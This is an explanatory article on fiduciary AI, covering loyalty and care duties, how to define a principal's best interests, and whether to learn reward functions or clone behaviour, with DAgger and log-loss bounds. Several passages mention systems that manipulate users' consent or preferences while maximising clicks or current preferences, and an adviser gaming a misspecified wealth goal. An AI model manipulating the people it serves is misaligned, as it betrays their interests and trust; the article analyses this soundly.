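# Learning a principal's interests from behaviour, feedback or a reward function in fiduciary AI

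## Fiduciary duty, policies and reward functions

A fiduciary has been entrusted with some power over another person's affairs and must by law act with loyalty and care toward that person, who is called the principal. Trustees, lawyers, doctors and investment advisers are common examples. When a fiduciary hands part of the work to software, such as a program that manages a portfolio, the duty stays with the person or company that operates the software. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) uses the term "fiduciary AI" for an AI system that upholds the duties its operator owes.

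To build the principal's interests into a fiduciary AI system, a designer can train it to act as people act or train it on what people approve of. The designer can also first estimate a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are for the principal, and then have the system maximise the score. Benthall and Shekman advise against the first two methods in one sentence of a footnote, with one clause of explanation. Judging this advice requires some law, to establish what the system owes and to whom, and a little mathematics, to establish how the three kinds of training differ.

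### Loyalty and care

Few people can be their own doctor, lawyer and portfolio manager, so they rely on experts, which leaves them exposed. A patient, for example, cannot easily tell whether an operation is necessary or is recommended because it is profitable. Legal scholars give two accounts of why the law protects people in this position. One, which Benthall and Shekman take from Tamar Frankel, is based on entrustment: clients hand over power over their bodies, money or legal position, which makes them vulnerable to whoever holds that power, so they need more protection than the good faith that any commercial deal requires.

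In the other account, from law and economics, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel treat the relationship as a contract that the parties cannot write in full. Nobody can list in advance what an adviser should do in every market, and the client would struggle to check the adviser's work against such a list. The duties of loyalty and care fill the gap with the terms the parties would have reached if they could have negotiated a complete contract, and a court later applies those terms to what the adviser did. Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that it remains contested whether fiduciary duties are more than default contract terms. On either account, the duties matter most in situations that explicit instructions don't cover.

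Loyalty concerns whose interests the fiduciary serves. It rules out self-dealing, and a breach need not harm anyone. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client, which is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. Care concerns how well the fiduciary does the job. It requires fiduciaries to inform themselves properly before deciding, to a standard that depends on their role. Courts and legislatures have developed these broad standards into narrower duties for each field, such as medical confidentiality and, for trustees, the prudent investor rule, which ties the management of trust money to modern portfolio theory.

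Benthall and Shekman apply the incomplete-contract argument to software. Most people do not read the terms they accept online. A system trained to maximise, for example, clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in a way that gets uninformed consent from users, even if no engineer intended this. Consent is therefore a poor guarantee that the system serves the person who gave it, and Benthall and Shekman hold that it is never enough on its own for principals of a fiduciary system.

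A person can become a fiduciary by taking up a role that carries the duties automatically, such as trustee, or because a court finds that a particular relationship has developed in a way that deserves the same treatment. Power over someone's interests is not enough, since employers have considerable power over their employees' interests but, as Lange points out, are not their fiduciaries. On Lange's account, the deciding factor is an undertaking, express or implied, to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Lange argues that a company gives such an undertaking when it designs an assistant to present itself as attentive and concerned for the user, and that the undertaking can bind the company even if its terms of service disclaim it.

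The law in late 2026 has generally not gone that far. According to Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a conversational assistant owes its user no fiduciary duty and could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge, although a firm that is already a fiduciary remains answerable for work it automates. The European Union went further for one narrow class of business, data intermediaries, which stand between individuals and the firms wanting to use their data. Under Recital 33 of its 2022 Data Governance Act, these intermediaries "bear fiduciary duty towards the individuals", and the operative clause, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires them to act in people's best interest when helping them exercise their rights. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed repealing the act, moving the rules on intermediaries into another law,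 making them voluntary and cutting the list of obligations. A year later, negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt a position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In the United States, Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, propose a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of AI agents, limited to the task the user has delegated. They put the duty on companies because software has neither legal personhood nor assets to pay damages with. They think creating the duty will take a statute or regulation, since the common law finds an agency relationship only where the principal directly controls the agent. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users toward their own products against the users' interests,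 use data only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. None of these four obligations concerns how a system should learn what its user's interests are.

### Obedience and best interests

Lawyers read the duty of loyalty as requiring either obedience to the principal's directions or the use of discretion to serve the principal's best interests, which may differ from what the principal asked for. Benthall and Shekman adopt the best-interests reading for AI. They follow the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who favour it because consumers cannot understand how complex systems work. Instructions to such a system are always incomplete, and its design can influence which instructions people give.

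Benthall and Shekman give the example of a user who tells an email provider to delete a message. An obedient provider deletes it, while one acting in the user's best interests keeps it for a short while in case the user pressed the button by accident.

Most of the time the two readings agree, and the law of agency requires both. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American statement of that law, which defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A system that obeys instructions must still exercise judgment. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, what conduct is off limits, or when it should check with the user.

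The readings conflict when a principal clearly asks for something that would harm them. Erickson would have a fiduciary assistant refuse advice on self-harm but answer a question about vaping with a warning, and draws the line between such cases according to how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether other people bear it. Erickson rightly treats the threat to the user's autonomy as a serious objection, since a system free to decide what is good for people could become very overbearing. The law limits this risk by requiring a fiduciary to serve the principal's interests only within a role, so the designer of an investment system has to work out what is good for the client as an investor and can leave the rest of the client's life alone. Whom the system serves and whom it only obeys also depends on its role. Benthall and Shekman imagine a medical system that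 serves the best interests of its patients but simply obeys the staff who operate it, because the staff are not its principals.

What counts as success in training depends on what loyalty means. If loyalty meant obedience, a designer could check whether the system did as it was told. Under the best-interests reading, a system can follow every instruction and still be disloyal, so the designer needs another standard for training and testing.

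### States, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to choose actions by their consequences, provides the terms for such a standard. For example, suppose a system decides once a year what to do with a client's pot of savings. The *state* is the situation the system faces, which here is either a full pot or an empty one. An *action* is something the system can do in a state. With a full pot it can keep the money invested or spend it all, and with an empty pot it can do nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, such as "keep the money invested if the pot is full".

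A *reward function*, written r(s, a), gives a number for taking action a in state s. Suppose that keeping the pot for a year is worth 1 to the client, who lives a little better on the income. Spending it is worth 10 at once, and an empty pot is worth 0 from then on. Each year of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.95, a reward of 1 next year counts as 0.95 today. If β is below 1, an endless series of such rewards adds up to a finite sum.

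The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the client can expect from that state onward if the system acts as well as possible. Benthall and Shekman give the standard equation for it:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + β E( V(s′) | s, a ) }

For each available action, the formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, s′. Because the next state may be uncertain, E denotes the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The maximum is the largest of these sums, and the best policy takes the action that achieves it in every state.

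Keeping the full pot for ever is worth 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.95 that is 20, twice the 10 from spending, so the best policy keeps the pot. With β = 0.8 it is 5, so the best policy spends. The best policy changes at β = 0.9, where both choices are worth 10. If investing becomes riskier, with one chance in ten each year that the pot is empty by the next, keeping it for ever with β = 0.95 is worth 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), about 6.9, and the best policy is again to spend.

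The reward function was the same in all three calculations, but the policy changed with the client's patience and the state of the market. A reward function describes what things are worth to the client, whereas a policy specifies what to do under a particular discount factor and set of risks.

### Three routes from data to a policy

A designer can get a policy out of human data by three routes, which differ in what the designer fits to what.

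Behaviour-based learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. Each record pairs a situation with what somebody did in it. If clients with a full pot spent it in seven cases out of ten, the trained policy spends a full pot with probability 0.7.

In feedback-based learning, the designer fits the system's policy to people's judgements of its actions. The system takes or proposes an action, a person approves of it, criticises it or prefers an alternative, and training makes the approved actions more likely. Clients who approve of spending and criticise waiting will push the policy toward spending, regardless of what they would have done themselves. Behaviour-based and feedback-based learning together make up the direct route, in which the data train the policy without a separate reward function.

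Reward-based learning adds that middle step. The designer fits a reward function to the data and then computes a policy that maximises value under it, as in the calculations above. The data can be actions, verdicts or anything else that bears on the client's interests. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would have been optimal, and there are usually many. A client who keeps the pot year after year could have the rewards of 1 and 10 used here, but many other pairs would explain the same record.

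A designer can therefore use the same kind of data for either route. A record of past trades can be used to train a policy that trades the same way, or to estimate what the trader wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, belongs to the reward-based route despite its name, because it fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers before it trains the policy.

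### Benthall and Shekman's procedure and its footnote

Benthall and Shekman set the training question inside a six-step procedure for designing a fiduciary system or auditing an existing one:

1. Context: establish the sector the system works in, with its purposes, roles and norms.
2. Identification: determine who the principals are, and whether some take priority over others.
3. Assessment: find out what the principals' best interests are, from data, from legal standards or from both.
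4. Aggregation: combine those interests if there is more than one principal.
5. Loyalty: align the system with the result, and observe the narrower duties of loyalty in the field.
6. Care: bring the prudence that the context demands to everything else, including the assumptions a learning method falls back on where data are thin.

They consider working through these questions "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law, much of which is unsettled. In their view, the designer has to answer the legal question of whose interests count before any technical question.

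In the assessment step, Benthall and Shekman allow designers to combine data, machine learning and "reasonable person standards", meaning legal rules that fix the interests of a normal person in a given role. In footnote 16, attached to this point, they grant that some researchers have had better results from using observed human behaviour or feedback to train a policy directly, instead of training a reward function. They cite the 2013 paper on Policy Shaping by Griffith and colleagues and a 2010 paper by Knox and Stone, who developed a method called TAMER. Both papers concern feedback. Benthall and Shekman do not recommend training a policy directly "as a way of achieving Fiduciary AI", because they say fiduciary AI is "specifically concerned with the best interests of the principals".

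The footnote also rejects the shortcut of inferring reward functions from observable states of the world, which treats the way things are as evidence of what people want. It does so because people have proposed fiduciary AI as a cure for problems with the status quo, such as market failure.

### The argument behind the footnote

Benthall and Shekman do not spell out how a concern with best interests tells against training a policy directly. The following argument is a reconstruction, pieced together from the footnote and from the rest of their article:

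1. A fiduciary system owes its duty to the principal's best interests.
2. A policy that a designer trains directly on human behaviour or feedback comes to match what people do or what they approve of.
3. What people do and approve of departs from their best interests, most of all where they need a fiduciary.
4. A reward function that the designer learns separately can represent those interests better.

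The conclusion is that the designer of a fiduciary system should learn a reward function first and then optimise a policy against it.

Premise 1 is that loyalty means acting in the principal's best interests. If loyalty meant obedience, the argument would fail, because a system that did what people asked for would already be doing its duty.

Premise 2 follows from what it means to fit a policy to data, provided that nothing else influences the training. It covers two targets, a person's conduct and their approval, which may differ. For example, many people approve of saving but do not save.

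Premise 3 claims that there is a gap between people's best interests and what they do or say they prefer, and that this gap is widest where they might want a fiduciary. Benthall and Shekman support the first claim by pointing to cognitive biases in behaviour and framing effects in stated preferences. For the second, they observe that a person might want a fiduciary service "precisely when one is *unable* to act" in their own best interest. This ties the argument to fiduciaries in particular. People hire an adviser for the decisions they handle badly, so the record of those decisions would be least useful where the adviser has to act. The same reasoning appears in the footnote on market failure, applied to the state of the world instead of the person's conduct.

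The argument needs premise 4 to compare the routes, because the first three premises count against the direct route but give no reason to think any other route is better. Premise 4 also has to hold when both routes start from the same record, since Benthall and Shekman list observed behaviour and stated preferences among the sources for a reward function too. In the footnote they object to fitting a policy directly to such data, not to using the data. Elsewhere in the article they say that a designer with a reward function could combine behaviour with measurements of well-being, or learn a client's rewards at one level of patience and then give advice at a higher one. For the client with the pot of savings, the second option would mean leaving the rewards at 1 and 10, raising β from 0.8 to 0.95, and advising the client to keep the money.

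The word "can" makes premise 4 ambiguous. If it means only that some learned reward function would do better, the premise is easy to accept but supports very little. To support a recommendation, the premise has to mean that a competent designer, using the available data and methods, would usually produce a system that serves the principal better than a directly trained policy would.

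## What a principal's best interests are

The argument against direct training starts from the premise that a fiduciary must act in the principal's best interests. A designer has to decide what those interests are before training or testing a system to serve them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals for an AI system that serves one person: following the person's instructions, carrying out their intentions, satisfying the preferences their behaviour reveals, satisfying the preferences they would have if they were informed, promoting their well-being, and doing what is morally right.

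For a fiduciary, Gabriel's list needs some changes. Intentions can come under instructions, as the sensible reading of them. Stated preferences need a separate entry from revealed preferences, because what people say they want can differ from what they do, and designers collect data on both. The law also sets its own standards, which a fiduciary has to meet whatever its designer thinks about ethics. Morality can be left out, because Gabriel includes it largely to account for other people's claims (stealing may be in someone's interest, but they are not entitled to do it), and a fiduciary already has to respect many of those claims by obeying the general law. The revised list is instructions, revealed preferences, stated preferences, informed preferences, well-being and a legal standard of interest.

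### From instructions to well-being

The simplest target for a fiduciary AI is the principal's instructions, but these tend to leave things out. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to optimise her wealth for retirement. She wants a comfortable old age, but the adviser maximises her expected wealth by making very risky investments. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next client is rich on paper when she retires, but her assets would lose nearly all their value if she tried to sell them.

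Revealed preferences are the preferences that a person's choices show. A system can observe choices without anyone spelling out a goal. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, because they don't know the consequences, suffer from addiction, or give far too much weight to the present. Gabriel also quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who says that people with few opportunities and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others would. An adviser that learned only from such a client's choices would conclude that the client needed very little.

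Stated preferences are what a person says they want, for example when comparing two options. They can cover situations the person has never faced, but the answer depends on the question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates *welfare preferences*, which concern only what is good for oneself, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which also include moral and social concerns. A client can sincerely say that she prefers a portfolio without arms manufacturers even though it is worse for her.

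Informed preferences, sometimes called ideal preferences, are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. Using them as the target avoids simple mistakes, such as choosing a fund without knowing its fees. But nobody can observe a fully informed person, so someone has to infer what that person would want. Being informed also doesn't guarantee that a person's goals are good. Gabriel notes that, on David Hume's view, a rational and fully informed person could still set out to ruin themselves. Other philosophers, including Kant, hold that reason also rules out worthless goals, but they disagree about which ones are worthless.

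Changes in preference cause a further problem. When a client revises a preference after learning something, the later preference is better informed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can also drift, or change because people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to an addictive environment. In those cases neither preference is better informed, so the idea of informed preference gives no reason to follow one over the other.

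Well-being is what is good for a person, whether or not they want it. Some philosophers equate it with pleasant experience or satisfied desires, but the most widespread accounts list several goods, including health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. Gabriel finds less disagreement about these goods than about which ends are rational. But the list doesn't specify how to weigh the goods against each other, including how much autonomy should count against the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some values have no common scale, so a single score suits only narrow tasks in which people readily trade one thing against another, such as planning a trip.

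### A criterion for people who choose inconsistently

Standard economics infers that a person prefers x to y if they choose x when both are on offer. The inference fails for someone who chooses x on Monday and y on Friday. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a measure of welfare for such people that is still based on their choices.

They describe each decision by a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options. The *ancillary condition* d is a circumstance that may affect the choice but should not matter to somebody evaluating it on the person's behalf, such as the time of day or which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations whose choices count as evidence. The criterion, written P*, is then:

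x P* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

In words, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose a gambler can leave his savings invested, withdraw them for free, or withdraw them through a service that charges $50. He leaves them invested on Monday mornings but withdraws them on Friday nights at the racetrack. He never pays the $50 when a free withdrawal is available, so the free withdrawal is better for him than the costly one. The criterion does not rank withdrawing for free against staying invested, because he has chosen each when the other was available. An adviser relying on the criterion could save him the fee but could not justify refusing him the money.

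Unlike everyday choices, P* can never form a cycle. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that a person is offered all three. The presence of x rules out choosing y, y rules out z, and z rules out x. The person would have to choose nothing, which contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that people choose something from every finite set. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks more pairs than any other criterion that never overrules a choice.

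Because this method never overrules a choice that counts as evidence, an analyst who wants to call the gambler's Friday withdrawal a mistake has to remove Friday nights from G. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there is evidence that the person misperceived the options through a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in sound ones. One example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into the road while traffic is coming from the right. Another is addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward whenever something associated with the drug is present. They would judge an addict's welfare by choices made away from such cues, including commitments made in advance.

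If similar evidence held for gambling, excluding his Friday-night choices would make staying invested the better option. Without such evidence, Monday's choice might be the better guide because he makes it away from temptation, or Friday's might be because he appreciates what a night at the races is worth to him only then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that patterns of choice cannot settle this. Asking him which choice he would rather follow doesn't settle it either, because his answer is another choice made on a particular day.

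### Standards that the law supplies

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role instead of trying to match its user's preferences. Fiduciary law already contains such standards. Benthall and Shekman's main example is the prudent investor rule, which on their reading reduces a trustee's task to maximising risk-adjusted returns, with no need to consider other aspects of well-being. They suggest that courts could develop a similar "prudent user rule" for online services. In their hypothetical case, a social media company accused of harming its users replies that engagement shows what users want. Drawing on addiction research, a court could find the company negligent for using engagement to measure users' interests.

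The investment rule leaves more room for individual circumstances than their summary suggests. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) includes the official comments to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for American states. The comments compare the rule to the "reasonable person" test in accident law, because it measures a trustee against other prudent trustees in a similar position. A similar position includes similar beneficiaries, so a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one that accumulates money for a rich young heir. The current version in the Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025) requires trustees to consider beneficiaries' other resources, their need for cash and any special value an asset has for them. The rule therefore mostly replaces the beneficiaries' judgement about how to invest,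 but trustees must still consider their needs. It is also only a default, so whoever sets up the trust can change it, and the beneficiaries can excuse the trustee from it if they are all capable and not misinformed.

Trusts are a special case, because the beneficiaries usually didn't choose the trustee and may not have supplied the money. For clients who hire an investment adviser, the US Securities and Exchange Commission includes the client's own aims in the definition of their best interest. It requires advice in the client's best interest, "based on the client's objectives", according to ThinkAdvisor's *The SEC Investment Adviser Standard of Conduct* (2019).

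Medicine has two standards for making decisions on behalf of patients who can't decide for themselves, such as those who are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Under *substituted judgement*, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would choose if they could, going by their earlier statements, beliefs and decisions. This is an informed preference, estimated by somebody else. Under *best interests*, in the narrower medical sense, the decision-maker tries to choose what is good for the patient, considering factors such as survival, pain and the chance of recovery. This is closer to well-being. American courts generally turn to best interests when there is too little evidence of what the patient would have chosen. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the test but requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs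 and values, so in practice the two standards overlap.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest something similar for people whose own choices are all suspect. An analyst would instead use the choices of people who resemble them but whose decision-making is sound. Unlike substituted judgement, this shows what similar people choose, and a particular patient might have chosen differently.

Neither medical standard applies to a patient who can decide. In both countries a competent adult may refuse treatment, even if doctors think the refusal is unwise and even if the patient will die as a result. Under the English act, competence depends on whether the patient can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a patient lacks competence.

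### Three cases where the targets disagree

Suppose the gambler asks for all his savings on a Friday night. A second client wants to sell her shares in arms manufacturers for political reasons, which is expected to lower her return by 0.3 percentage points a year. On $200,000 growing at 5 per cent a year for twenty years, that would cost her about $30,000. A competent patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and will probably die without it.

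| Target | Gambler | Divesting client | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Pay out | Sell | Don't treat |
| Revealed preferences | Unclear, if he withdraws only at the racetrack | Unclear, if she has never had the choice | Unclear, unless she has refused before |
| Stated preferences | Depends on when someone asks | Sell | Don't treat |
| Informed preferences | Probably keep invested | Sell, if she accepts the cost | Don't treat, unless "informed" means correcting her faith |
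| Well-being | Keep invested | Depends on the weight of money against conscience | Treat, unless autonomy outweighs survival |
| Legal standard | Depends on the fiduciary's role | Depends on the role and the state | Don't treat |

Whether a fiduciary can legally refuse to give the gambler money depends on the fiduciary's role. A trustee with discretion over payments can refuse, whereas an adviser can warn a client who owns the account but normally has no right to withhold the money.

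If the divesting client is a trust beneficiary, whether her convictions can be part of her interests also depends on where she lives. Benthall and Shekman use a similar example and conclude that a trustee would not necessarily have to follow a wish to divest. The official comment in the Colorado Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2021) is stricter, and treats social investing as a breach of loyalty if it sacrifices beneficiaries' interests for the benefit of others, for example by accepting below-market returns. The Delaware Code, however, lets a fiduciary considering beneficiaries' needs take account of their personal values, including a desire for sustainable investing. If the client has hired an adviser instead, her convictions can be among her objectives.

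The patient's case rules out a reading of the first premise on which "best interests" means well-being and well-being gives priority to survival. On that reading, a doctor who respected her refusal would be disloyal, yet the law requires the doctor to respect it. Informed preference gives the right answer here only if "informed" is read narrowly. The doctor should make sure the patient understands what a transfusion does and what will happen without one. Whether her religion is true is also, in a sense, a fact, but a designer who counted it as relevant could overrule almost anyone.

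Many people would want the system to protect the gambler and obey the patient, but no single row of the table reliably produces both results. The two decisions differ in quality. The gambler's request contradicts what he chooses on other days, and he makes it when his judgement may be poor. The patient understands the alternative and has a settled conviction.

### The objection from paternalism

A fiduciary that acts on its own view of someone's interests replaces their judgement with its own. The fiduciary may be wrong, since it knows only a small part of the person's life. A company could also disguise its own interests as the client's. For example, a company that earns fees on clients' savings has a reason to consider withdrawals unwise. And a single AI system could impose the same idea of a good life on millions of people. Some alignment researchers, however, want to go beyond preferences.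 According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), standards suited to a system's role may in some circumstances override preferences to better support people's wants, relationships and institutions.

Limiting the system to the principal's role prevents a lot of interference, but conflicts within the role can be just as sharp. A conflict over a transfusion, for example, is plainly a medical matter. A narrow scope can even make a system more paternalistic. If it considers the divesting client only as an investor, it counts the $30,000 loss but nothing that could outweigh it. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that legal standards may let designers ignore important differences between users.

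A better reply is that the system may depart from a request only in ways the principal would endorse if they knew the facts and had time to think. This works best when the principal has actually given the endorsement. If the gambler tells his adviser on Monday to delay any large withdrawal by 48 hours, an adviser who delays one on Friday is following the gambler's own plan, and the gambler still makes the final decision. A hypothetical endorsement protects him much less, because the designer decides both what to ask and what he would say. Even an actual endorsement can be unreliable if the system has influenced it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system optimising for someone's current preferences may manipulate them, and that it is unclear how to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence.

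Disclosure also leaves the decision with the principal. The system explains its recommendation and the drawbacks of the request, then does as the principal asks. The trust-law rule that lets capable, informed beneficiaries excuse a trustee works in much the same way. Disclosure is probably enough for the divesting client and the patient, but it does little for a gambler who already knows the odds.

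These replies answer most of the objection, but they weaken the premise. A fiduciary system owes the principal its best judgement of their interests when it gives advice and when they have left a decision to it. Once a capable and informed principal has decided, that decision should normally stand, and the system needs good evidence that something has impaired their choice even to delay it. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows a person's values for certain and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. Such an assistant also puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, and may refuse to help them harm others.

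### What behaviour and feedback could measure

Under the weaker premise, the principal's own choices and words matter more than Benthall and Shekman suggest in their footnote. But some targets cannot be learned from such data, however much a designer collects.

Records of behaviour measure revealed preferences almost by definition, though only for choices that people face. Gabriel notes that emergencies are rare in such records and can matter a great deal. Informed preferences require a correction for ignorance and bias. Carroll and colleagues (2024) recognise this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where they associate ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases with informed ones. The correction has to come from outside the record. The gambler's choices, for example, can't show whether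 to discard Monday's or Friday's. But after an analyst discards Friday's, the remaining choices are still a record of behaviour, and a designer could train a policy directly on them. So the gap between raw behaviour and best interests is a reason to select the data carefully, but doesn't by itself favour learning a reward function.

Feedback measures whatever the designer asks about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the people who compare chatbots' answers for training are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would want as users. A designer could also aim feedback at a legal standard by asking an experienced trustee whether a decision was prudent, or at informed preferences by asking clients a year later whether they were glad of it. Such feedback would still be what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social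 Norms* (2026) calls a static snapshot, which stays fixed as the user and the world change.

Well-being is harder to learn from behaviour or feedback, because people can choose or approve of things that are bad for them. Measuring it takes other data, such as health records and surveys of how people's lives are going. Benthall and Shekman caution that these data can be a noisy guide to a principal's interests within a particular role. For example, a financial adviser's client may be happier this year for reasons unrelated to their portfolio.

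Other people's behaviour and judgements can reveal a lot about what the law requires of a fiduciary, though the client's own behaviour reveals very little. Nay built thousands of test labels from US court opinions on fiduciary duty and proposes using such legal data as feedback in reinforcement learning. The rule for trustees has referred to other people's behaviour since 1830, when a Massachusetts court told trustees to observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs". A designer who follows that advice has to decide who is prudent, and ideas of prudence change. A policy trained to copy careful trustees would once have learned to buy long-term bonds. According to comments printed by the Maine Legislature, these seemed the ideal investment for a trust, and shares seemed too risky, until inflation exposed an unanticipated danger in bonds.

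## Learning from behaviour: copying what people do

The most common form of behaviour-based learning is behavioural cloning, in which the system learns to predict what the person in the records would do in a given situation, and then does it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that learned to follow a forest trail this way. A hiker walked the trail wearing cameras, and researchers labelled each image with the direction the hiker took. A neural network learned to predict the direction from the image, and the drone flew in the predicted direction.

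### From records to a policy

For a fiduciary system, the records might be an adviser's past decisions. Each record is a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations together with the action the adviser took in each one. The designer picks a class of candidate policies, usually everything a certain neural network can express, and training searches for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the quantity to minimise, called the log loss, as

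Σᵢ Σₕ log( 1 / π(aᵢₕ | xᵢₕ) )

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation x, and i and h index the trajectories and the steps in each. A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives it probability 1, and a lot if that probability is close to 0.

A policy trained on clients who spent a full pot of savings in seven cases out of ten also spends it with probability 0.7, because that probability minimises this loss. Over ten such records, the loss is 6.1 at 0.7, 6.9 at 0.5 and 7.6 at 0.9. The calculation doesn't include what keeping or spending the pot is worth to the client. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the person being copied acts well.

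Language models learn in much the same way. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behavioural cloning in which the text is the situation and the token is the action. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of how the model should respond. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies this fine-tuning as behavioural cloning for AI agents that carry out long tasks. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on transcripts of good financial advisers is therefore copying the advisers' behaviour.

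### How small errors grow

A system trained on the adviser's records can, through its own actions, get into situations that the records don't cover. Suppose it mistakenly puts half a client's money into one company. The adviser never managed such a portfolio, so the records contain no example of how to fix it, and the system is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

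*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Then the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

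With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, a tenth of the highest possible cost. The policy could go wrong at any of 100 steps, each with a probability of 0.001, and a mistake can affect at most 100 steps, so the expected cost is at most 100 × 0.001 × 100. This slightly overstates the cost, since a late mistake affects fewer steps, but in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The designer trains a first policy on the expert's records and lets it act. The expert then says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The designer adds these answers to the records, trains a new policy on the enlarged set and repeats the process. This trains the final policy on corrections for the kinds of mistakes it makes.

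DAgger's bound is uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in situations that the learned policies reach and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound without the constant is 0.1, compared with 10 for behavioural cloning.

The improvement depends on being able to recover from mistakes. An adviser can rebalance a lopsided portfolio, so u may be small. But if the system has spent the client's savings, even an expert can't get them back, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 10. DAgger also needs continual access to the expert, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes may not be feasible. Because the method works by letting half-trained policies make mistakes, a responsible fiduciary would have to run them in a simulation.

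### What later theory changed

The older theory, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises it, held that behavioural cloning could need an amount of data that grows with the square of the task's length, while interactive methods could manage with an amount proportional to the length. Foster and colleagues showed that behavioural cloning with the log loss can avoid any dependence on length if three conditions hold. The class of candidate policies must include the expert's own policy, the same parameters must serve every step, and the total reward for the task must stay within a fixed range R. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learned policy then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

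8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded trajectories. For example, with R = 1, a million candidates, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

The proof uses whole trajectories. The copy and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's records are enough to estimate it. A disagreement can lower the total reward by at most R, however early it happens. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

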